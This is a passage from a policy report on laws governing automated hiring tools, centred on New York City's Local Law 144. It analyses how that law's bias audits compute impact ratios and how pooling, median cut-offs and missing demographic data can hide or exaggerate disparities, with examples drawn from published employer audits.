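Applicants often don't know that software scored them, which is why the *Mobley* court had to match people's applications to a list of Workday's customers. Colorado's notices would partly fix this. From January 2027 an employer must tell people that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds of data it used. The applicant can correct false facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores". They can also ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of applicants per vacancy will probably argue that reviewing rejections is not commercially reasonable.

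Connecticut requires employers to give written notice before the decision. The notice must state the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the categories and sources of personal data it uses. The vendor must supply the information the employer needs for the notices, and it can agree by contract to give them itself.

Neither state lets applicants sue over a missing notice, so only the Attorney General can act. Colorado's Attorney General must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act's first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. That is a small budget for policing every employer, landlord, lender and insurer in the state that uses such a tool, so the notices will depend heavily on voluntary compliance.

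Illinois has had a notice duty since January 2026 but has no rules on how to meet it. The Department of Human Rights proposed rules on 15 May and postponed them within weeks, citing the need for "continued collaboration with other state agencies" (quoted in Ogletree Deakins, 2026). The statutory duty remains in effect (Seyfarth, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules*, 2026).

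California's record-keeping rules may matter more to plaintiffs than any notice. Employers there must record the race, sex and national origin of each applicant, unless another law forbids it. The new regulations extend the retention period for these records from two years to four, and require employers to keep the tool's data as well, including data used to customise it for a particular employer. Because the regulations define an agent as an employer, a vendor acting as an agent would have to keep its records too. An applicant in California could calculate an impact ratio from records that employers elsewhere may stop collecting once the federal requirement is gone.

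### Business objections and the replies

The main complaint against Colorado's 2024 act was its cost. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* reports that business groups criticised its broad risk-management obligations and impact assessments. Legislators largely accepted this criticism. The remaining duties are mostly to keep records and share information, which a vendor can do once for all its customers. Where a state only clarifies existing law, as California's council says it did, the main expense is liability for discrimination, which employers already faced.

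Few of the differences between state laws are contradictions, though employers also object to conflicting rules. National Law Review's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) describes a "rapidly expanding patchwork" of state laws. An employer that keeps records for four years satisfies both California's rule and Colorado's three-year minimum, and one notice before the decision and another after a rejection would cover Connecticut and Colorado. Even Texas's AI statute, which provides that disparate impact alone does not prove an intent to discriminate, does not stop a vendor from meeting stricter standards elsewhere. Employers have better grounds to complain about uncertainty, because an Illinois employer that wants to comply cannot find out what a sufficient notice looks like.

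The most serious conflict is between the states and the federal government. California gives credit for a good response to bad test results, such as retraining the model to raise the women's ratio. That response could count as intentional discrimination under the reasoning of the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion.

Civil rights groups reject the idea that vendors should be exempt because employers make the final choice. The ACLU's complaint against HireVue and Intuit rests on the view that a company that builds and runs the scoring shares responsibility for the result. That view is persuasive in the hypothetical case. Each of the five employers sees only its own disparity and might attribute it to its applicants, while the vendor can see the same ratio at all five and is the only company able to retrain the model.

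### Federal attempts to override state law

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It singled out Colorado's 2024 act as "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side in its lawsuit. Federal pressure may have sped up Colorado's retreat but did not start it, since the governor had already convened the working group behind the new law in autumn 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's case could still delay SB 26-189.

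An executive order alone cannot override a state statute. Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed every federal preemption effort since December 2025, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order, but Congress could still preempt state AI laws.

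In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The draft's effect on state hiring laws would depend on how broadly courts read it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those "related to AI development". Colorado's documentation duties for vendors might fit that description, but New York's amendment almost certainly does not, because it applies equally to a paper test.

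Title VII also expressly preserves state discrimination laws, except where they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. Vendors and employers could try to invoke that exception by arguing that disparate impact liability forces them to hire by race or sex. The Justice Department's constitutional argument poses a larger threat to state laws. The Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, so if the Supreme Court held that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to discriminate, New York's and Illinois's provisions would be vulnerable along with Title VII's.

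## New York City's Local Law 144: what the bias audit measures

Unlike the five state laws, New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias testing of some screening tools. The City Council passed it on 10 November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. Since 5 July 2023, the city has enforced the law's main rule, which bars employers from using these tools unless an independent auditor has compared their results by sex and race within the past year. The law calls this comparison a bias audit.

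### Which tools the law covers

*Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. An AEDT is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters do not count.

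The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits which tools the law covers, based on both the technology and how an employer uses it. The software must make a prediction or a classification, and a computer must at least partly choose the inputs and how much each one matters. A knockout question does not meet this definition because the employer picks both the question and the required answer. The age limits that the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of coding into its software apparently would not meet it either, although they are a clear example of discrimination by software that reached a federal court.

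On use, the rule says that an employer "substantially" relies on a tool only if it does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

An early draft also covered employers that used the output to "modify" such conclusions, but the final rule dropped that word. The second condition leaves a wide gap in the law's coverage. An employer that gives a match score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each is using an AEDT. An employer that weights all three equally is not, although a third of the total can easily decide who gets an interview. The same product can therefore be an AEDT at one company and not at another. Few employers write such weights down, so an employer mostly judges for itself whether the law applies.

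The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position. In a June 2023 FAQ, the City of New York says the law does not cover software that scans a résumé bank or invites people to apply. Workday's Fetch, which searches past applicants, therefore seems to fall outside the law. The person must also work at an office in the city at least part of the time, or the job must be remote but attached to a city office. An employment agency located in the city is covered wherever the job is.

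### Who must act

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. The city says the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". The argument that carried Mobley past a motion to dismiss has no basis in the law's text, which does not mention agents. A vendor may still commission an audit and pass it to its customers, and has a commercial reason to do so, but a customer that relies on a defective audit is responsible for it.

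The auditor must be able to exercise "objective and impartial judgment". Anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool is disqualified, as is anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the vendor or the employer. The city keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no licence. One commenter on the draft rule, on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, objected that the city was leaving the auditing industry unregulated even though it has large clients to keep happy. Financial auditors also have an incentive to please clients, but they are subject to professional rules and a regulator.

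The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, or link to one, and keep it there for six months after it last uses the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rate and impact ratio, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also give the date it began using the tool.

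Employers must notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool on them, and the notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. NYU Langone Health, which received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, complained to the city that the wait would delay the hiring of nurses. The final rule largely resolves that problem by letting employers post a general notice on a careers page and wait the ten days only once, though applicants may never see the notice. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

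An employer that breaks the law owes up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each missing notice. An employer that used a tool for thirty days without an audit would owe up to $44,000 if the city charged every day after the first as a later violation.

### Whose records the auditor uses

An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, which may come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. The employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job, and the rule sets no minimum share of the data that each must contribute.

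Pooling data can therefore hide one employer's low impact ratio. Suppose a vendor's other customers advance 20,000 of 50,000 men and 20,000 of 50,000 women. Another employer adds its own data, having advanced 150 of 500 men and 75 of 500 women. Its own impact ratio for women is 0.5, but the ratio for the whole pool is 0.996, and the employer may publish the pooled ratio.

If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, such as invented applications. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for test data. It leaves both to the auditor, who must explain in the summary where the test data came from. The law also does not limit the age of historical data or specify which region it must cover. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring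 systems*, recommend limiting audits to the previous twelve months and to hiring connected with New York. Both work at Eticas.ai, which sells audit software, but the suggestion is sensible because a national vendor's audit may otherwise include few New Yorkers.

Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information, so they leave out people who did not state them.

### The two calculations

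If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares scoring rates, the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the department's worked example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The rates are 51.7% and 43.6%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

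The auditor repeats this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own ratio. The combined categories are a strength of the audit because they can reveal lower ratios that the separate categories hide. In the same worked example, women's overall ratio is 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Black men are at 0.81 and Native American women at 0.79.

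Some of these ratios also mean little because the groups are so small. The figure for Native American women is based on 17 people, of whom the tool selected seven, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women are well below that. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the 2% rule removed because it drops the groups most exposed to bias. Their objection is reasonable for large samples, since an auditor could omit a group of 19,000 from a pool of a million applicants, even though 19,000 people are enough for a reliable figure. In small samples, however, the rule keeps groups as small as the four-person ones in the department's other worked example,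 which has 168 applicants. A minimum number of applicants per group would make more sense than a percentage.

The rule also counts being "assigned a classification" as selection, even when the classification is unfavorable. Suppose a tool labels 40% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants "low". Black applicants have the highest rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00 and white applicants' is 0.75. A reader who assumes that a higher ratio is always better would conclude that the tool favors Black applicants, when it actually labels them "low" more often.

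The list of groups may soon be a problem too. The law takes its categories from those "required to be reported by employers" on the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has voted to abolish. An employer could argue that no category is left to audit. A court would more likely hold that the council meant the categories in use when it passed the law, but it would be safer for the city to write them into its own rule.

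### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The department says that its calculations are consistent with the Uniform Guidelines, but it did not adopt their four-fifths rule. In its worked example of scoring, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and 12 of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 3 of 12 Asian women. The impact ratio for the women is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer with this result may keep using the tool once it posts the figures and the notices. The City of New York confirms in its answers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

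The city reminds employers that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. Local Law 144 also preserves an applicant's right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights, to which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refers complaints of discrimination. A favorable audit is therefore no defence to a claim under Title VII, though an employer would surely offer it as evidence. If the results are unfavorable, a plaintiff can use them without a subpoena because they are public. Their usefulness depends on the underlying data, because a plaintiff must show what the tool did at the company being sued, and a ratio calculated from forty employers' pooled data does not show that.

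### Several jobs in one table

When a tool screens applicants for different jobs, pooling their records can hide a disparity even if all the records come from one company.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.39 |

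In each job, women advance at three quarters of the men's rate. When the jobs are pooled, women advance more often than men, and the audit would report a ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.72 for men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the women applied for job 1, where the tool advances about half of all applicants, and most of the men applied for job 2, where it advances about a fifth. The pooled rates mainly reflect who applied for which job.

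Pooling applicants across jobs can also produce a false alarm. If a tool advanced 60% of both sexes in job 1 and 20% of both in job 2, and 400 of 500 men but only 100 of 500 women applied for job 1, with the rest applying for job 2, the pooled rates would be 52% for men and 28% for women. The ratio would be 0.54, even though the tool advanced men and women at the same rate within each job.

The pymetrics data shows a milder form of the first effect in real applications, since the pooled ratios hid the adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues found that grouping positions by occupation hid it almost as well. Only in architecture and engineering did any group's ratio fall below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black and 0.79 for Asian applicants. They criticise the city because, in its worked example of selection, a vendor hands over records from several employers and the auditor adds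 them together.

One reason to pool data across jobs is that many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable ratio. Bommasani and colleagues could test only positions where at least 30 people had stated their race. But an auditor can avoid a misleading pooled table by comparing the groups within each job and then combining the comparisons. When the researchers did something similar across all positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, compared with 0.90 in the pooled data.

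### Above the median and below the cut-off

The scoring rate can also miss disparities. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Interviewed (top 20) | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The audit would show equality between men and women. The gap in interviews is 2.4 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Both rows can be true because the audit counts only whether each candidate scored above the median, not where they ranked within each half. Here, the men in the upper half ranked near the top, and the women in it ranked just above the median.

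The department's 2022 draft would have divided one group's average score by another's. That ratio has at least one weakness that the median-based measure avoids, because it changes when everyone's score rises by the same amount. If women average 50 points and men 60, the ratio is 0.83, but adding 100 points to every score raises it to 0.94 without changing anyone's rank. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that both measures can miss large differences. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but standard deviations of 14 and 6. Both measures give a ratio of 1, even though about 16% of the first group score above 64, compared with about 1% of the second. An employer that interviews only people above 64 would exclude almost all of the second group, while one that rejects only the very lowest scores would reject a larger share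 of the first.

The paper also used real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Checking each model for sex and for ethnicity gave twenty comparisons. In three of them, the company's pass mark produced a ratio below 0.8 for some group and the median did not. That is a fairly small share, but the median should work best when the cut-off is in the middle of the scale, as it was here. An employer that interviews only the top 5% uses a cut-off much further from the median.

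Filippi and colleagues, who work at the London company Holistic AI, propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. One of their two measures is the average of those ratios, and the other is the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In their examples, both measures detected the differences that the median missed. However, the simple versions they tested count every cut-off equally, including ones that no employer would use, and the researchers accept that better information about the likely cut-off would improve the measures. If an employer knows that it interviews 20 of 200 applicants, the ratio at that cut-off is the one that matters to applicants. The rule sets only minimum calculations, so an auditor can add that ratio.

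### What nobody has to measure

The audit does not cover age, because the EEO-1 categories include only race, ethnicity and sex. An employer could publish impact ratios that show no disparity for a tool that rejected everyone over fifty. The audit results that Workday's customers post under Local Law 144 will therefore not help a court decide the age claims in *Mobley*. The audit also omits disability, although group ratios would be a poor way to detect disability bias.

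The audit also does not measure accuracy. The auditor does not check whether high scorers do the job well, or whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another. A program that picked applicants by lottery would produce impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample, and its audit would look better than that of most tools that try to find good employees.

The audit also stops before interviews and job offers. When a tool gives scores or labels, the audit does not record what recruiters did with them. When the audit counts selections, the count may also reflect recruiters' decisions. In the department's example, 40 of 100 Hispanic women are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT", and the example does not separate the software's choices from those of the people reading its output.

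### What a whole hiring process looks like

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines how Barcelona Activa, the city of Barcelona's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies, from registration to hiring. The agency's analysts turn an employer's requirements into filters and keywords, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, read the profiles it returns, and send the employer a shortlist. The data covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

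Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlists looked uneven when broken down by type of job.

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.786 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.758 |
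| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.032 |

Women and men reached the shortlist at almost identical rates for jobs that paid less than €15,000. Women were less likely than men to reach it for full-time or better-paid jobs, and an overall figure would hide this difference.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that a New York-style compliance audit would have found the system non-discriminatory, which goes a little too far. A New York auditor would look at whom the tool or its users advanced, not at final hires, and the study's yearly figures suggest that shortlisting was unequal overall at the start. In 2017, roughly 18% of all candidates were shortlisted and the gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points, which implies a ratio of about 0.7 between their shortlisting rates. By 2022 the gap was below 1.3 points. An audit of shortlisting would have shown the disparity in the first year and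 perhaps cleared the process in the last. The stronger objection is that Local Law 144 would probably not have applied at all, because the analysts were searching a bank of registered candidates who had not applied for the specific job.

The study supports much weaker conclusions about TalentClue. Barcelona Activa, a public agency, could see who was registered, matched and shortlisted, which is enough to show where women fell behind. But it had no access to the platform's matching logic or to any tests of it. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, yet the agency kept no record of the keywords they chose or the candidates their searches left out. It also had no data on qualifications and did not systematically learn what employers did with the shortlists. The records therefore cannot show whether the gap came from the software, the analysts or differences between the candidates.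 Candidates aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, were missing entirely, but this might be because someone applied an age limit when preparing the data.

An employer that licenses a screening tool can measure its own outcomes by group, but it often needs the vendor's cooperation or an experiment to show that the vendor's model caused them.

### Matched résumés

In the usual experiment, researchers give a tool pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, such as the name. Qualifications are the same within each pair, so they cannot explain a difference in the results.

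In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each applicant a phone screen.

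The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, approved only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. If names had no effect, those two numbers would be about equal. The difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no reliable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8.

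Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after their initial training on text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the older generation consists of a single model. They also tested general-purpose models with one prompt, not any vendor's product. The experiment does show that replacing one model with another can reverse the direction of a bias. If a vendor changes its underlying model in March, its customers may still be relying on an audit of the old one until December.

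The output a model is asked for matters as much as which model is used. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by between 1% and 2.8%. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

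Paired tests compare profiles that differ only in the name, and they can detect bias that an impact ratio misses. If a model advances half of all applicants, a gap of two points gives an impact ratio of 0.96, which few people would question, but in a matched pair only the name can have caused that gap. However, paired tests miss bias tied to facts that both profiles share, which an impact ratio can detect. If a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, it will mark down two profiles that list the same college equally, and the test will show no difference. Most disparate impact claims concern effects like this, which arise from facts on the résumé, so a paired test that finds no difference would not answer them.

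### The case for a simple ratio

Many fairness measures compare how well a tool recognises strong candidates in each group. Calculating them requires knowing which candidates were strong, which an employer learns only about the people it hires. The impact ratio requires only a list of who applied, which group they belonged to and what the tool did with them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call the ratio limited and misleading as a test of fairness, but accept that these limited data needs make it usable on a tool already in operation. Calculating the ratio also requires no access to the vendor's model, and anyone can check the division. The ratio measures roughly what a plaintiff has to show at the first step of a disparate impact case.

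A commenter on the DCWP page complained that the law singled out software, noting that a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record of the reason. This also supports the city's approach, though perhaps he didn't intend it to, because software does leave a record and the city has at least required some employers to count what it contains.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes a more demanding audit that rescores each applicant with the protected traits, and any proxies for them, set to those of the favoured group. If the decision changes, a person reviews it. In tests on census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked as most suspect found 55% of the applicants it counted as harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers went by group membership. But the method defines harmed applicants as those whose result changes on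 rescoring, so its success is partly built into the definition. It has not been tried on hiring data, and someone must first decide which parts of a résumé are proxies for race or age, which is harder for a paragraph about running a church youth group than for a column marked "sex".

The city could improve its audit considerably without going that far. Calculating the ratio within each job, at the employer's actual cut-off, takes the same applicant records plus the job title and cut-off. In the invented examples above, this would replace a clean result with ratios of 0.75 and 0.33. The employer would still decide what to do about them.

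## What the published New York audit reports show

Local Law 144 requires employers to post their audit summaries on their own websites, and the city keeps no public collection of them, so anyone comparing the results has to find the reports one at a time. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 44 reports posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. One report may cover several tools or jobs, so the researchers counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. This gave 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations and carried out by 11 auditors.

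Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which has filed complaints over hiring assessments from Aon and HireVue, and the paper recommends stricter audit laws. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check their counts. Their judgment affects the results most in how they treat applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

### Finding the reports and keeping them

The search took hundreds of hours over 18 months. The researchers read careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, ran keyword searches, and looked through auditors' websites, where one report often led to several more by the same firm. They expect they missed some reports.

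Other reports disappeared because each tool needs a new audit every year, and some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address. The law requires only a summary of the most recent audit, so this is probably legal. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but they had to drop one report because its owner removed it before they had preserved it properly. In 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* counted about 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which had since taken them down. Companies still update pages in place. Eightfold's (2025) notice about its matching software is dated 21 March 2025 but lists the latest audit as 6 March 2026.

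The reports had no standard format and came as PDFs, slide decks and web pages. The researchers extracted some tables with software and copied others by hand, combined them into one dataset with a row for each group, and checked every row against the original. In some reports, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants shown beside it. The researchers could not tell which number was wrong, so they recorded the figures as printed. For 86% of the audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. They also could not find the job for 62% of the audits, though the law does not require its disclosure.

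### How many ratios fall below 0.8

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio is below 0.8. All of these low ratios come from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

Most audits have separate tables for sex, for race and for the two combined. Of all the tables, 23% contain a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the tables with such a ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, the disadvantaged group and the group with the highest rate varied with no clear pattern.

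The 53% figure is a share of audits, whereas the earlier *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, found that 96% of 386 published ratios exceeded 0.8. Both findings can be true because a full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If 4% of ratios fell below that threshold at random, about six in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell mistakenly describes the 96% as a share of audits.

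A low ratio in half the audits does not mean that half the tools are biased, because small samples can produce low ratios by chance. If a perfectly fair tool advances each applicant with a probability of one half, and two groups have 15 applicants each, chance alone will put one group's ratio below 0.8 more than half the time. Some published audits are about that small. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* compared five of the earliest reports.

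| Employer | Applications | Measure | Lowest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million, from several employers | Scoring | 0.82 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | Scoring | 0.903 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | Selection | 0.83 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | Selection | 0.33, in a group of fewer than 10 |
| Frito-Lay | Not published | Selection | 0.62 and 0.65 |

The Hartford's auditor warned that the ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". The two scoring audits look better than two of the three selection audits, but they cover far more applicants, and Bloomberg's selection audit did about as well as NBCUniversal's scoring audit. Gerchick and colleagues do not report results for selection and scoring tools separately, so their paper does not show whether the choice of measure matters.

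Some audits also didn't calculate the ratio as the rule requires. The rule requires dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contain a ratio above 1. The auditors had divided by another group's rate, in one case because they ignored groups with less than 2% of the data. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio. For example, if three groups advance at 60%, 50% and 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 when divided by the first group's rate and 0.90 when divided by the second's.

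### Whose applicants the figures describe

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data was nearly useless. One audit scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Even when an audit uses real records, they may come from other companies' applicants, because the rule lets auditors pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues do not count the pooled audits, and often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They found identical results in reports posted by different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all seem to have posted some of the same calculations, from audits of HireVue's tools by DCI Consulting Group. The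 ACLU's dispute with HireVue is a reason to check this finding, but the employers' own documents support it. Pfizer's copy of DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023) describes historical data from multiple employers, covering applicants across the country in 2021 and 2022.

The HireVue assessment sorts applicants into a top, middle and bottom tier. Pfizer compares the top two tiers with the bottom one, so applicants in the middle tier count as having passed. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), which Burlington posted, includes that comparison and also compares the top tier with the other two. The choice can change the result a great deal. If 30% of men and 20% of women reach the top tier, and 70% of men and 65% of women reach at least the middle, the ratio of the women's pass rate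 to the men's is 0.93 when the middle tier counts as passing and 0.67 when it doesn't. A reader therefore needs to know which tiers the employer interviews.

### An Eightfold table, line by line

Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives the results of an audit of its Match Score, the rating at issue in *Kistler*. BABL AI conducted the audit using data from January 2024 to December 2025. The table for sex has two rows.

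| | Candidates assessed | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,435,471 | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Male | 13,381,312 | 60.5% | 0.962 |

The counts are probably of applications, not people, because BABL AI described the same columns that way in its previous report. The scoring rates can exceed 50% because, as Eightfold explains, it counted candidates who scored "at or above" the median, while the city's rule counts only those above it. Match Scores move in half-point steps, so many candidates can share the median score, and Eightfold counts them all as successes. A lower threshold tends to bring ratios closer to 1, so the city's method might give somewhat lower ratios.

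By race, Hispanic candidates have the highest rate, 67.2%, and Asian candidates have the lowest, 63.0%, a ratio of 0.938. In the table combining race and sex, the lowest ratio is 0.880, for Asian women. Eightfold's table shows that 62.1% of Asian women met the bar, compared with 64.1% of Asian men, which contradicts its comment that women scored higher than men in every racial group.

Eightfold ran the tests itself, and BABL AI then reviewed them. In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers the previous year's audit, BABL AI says it interviewed staff, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. The report gives men a ratio of 0.932, but the rates beside it, 0.599 and 0.624, give 0.96. The mistake was probably innocent, since it made Eightfold look worse. But BABL AI still gave Eightfold a "PASS" on its criterion for accurate calculation.

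Under BABL AI's 2025 criteria, a vendor can pass with a ratio below 0.8 but must offer a justification based on the possible causes. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit that BABL AI had marked as failed.

Employers can adjust Eightfold's score by calibrating a job's requirements, but the 2025 test set no specific calibration, so its results may not hold for employers that use this feature. Jump Trading nevertheless posts BABL AI's 2025 report on its website, which covers tens of millions of applications to Eightfold's customers. Morgan Stanley also uses Eightfold but commissioned an audit of its own applications, in which the lowest ratio was 0.903, for Black men.

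### A hospital's selection table

The hospital system NYU Langone (2025) uses assessments from a company called Talent Plus, which recommend applicants or do not. Its table by race and sex includes these lines:

| | Applicants | Recommended | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women of two or more races | 11,286 | 8,018 | 71% | 1.0 |
| White men | 35,516 | 23,008 | 65% | 0.92 |
| Asian men | 27,951 | 16,188 | 58% | 0.82 |

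Women of two or more races had the highest rate among the groups that were large enough to count. Asian men came closest to the four-fifths threshold. If the assessments had recommended about 300 fewer of them, their ratio would have fallen below 0.8.

The gap between Asian men and the top group is 13 percentage points, about 24 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. The gap between Asian men and white men is about 18 standard errors. NYU Langone also writes that the assessments "do not demonstrate adverse impact across gender". In the first assessment, 76% of men and 73% of women received a recommendation. The ratio is 0.96, but the gap is nearly five standard errors.

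The plaintiffs in the Boston hair test case got past the first step of a disparate impact claim with a ratio closer to 1 than the one for Asian men at NYU Langone. A lawyer could make the same argument here, although these tables may combine many jobs, and a gap in the combined figures can disappear when each job is examined separately. The disparity is a reason to ask NYU Langone for its figures by job, which could confirm or explain it.

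### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and publish only how many there were. To see how much difference they could make, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rate each group could have. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded race or sex, the group's true rate lies between two limits:

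$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is what the group's selection rate would be if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is what the rate would be if the tool selected them all instead. Dividing each limit by the highest published selection rate for any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

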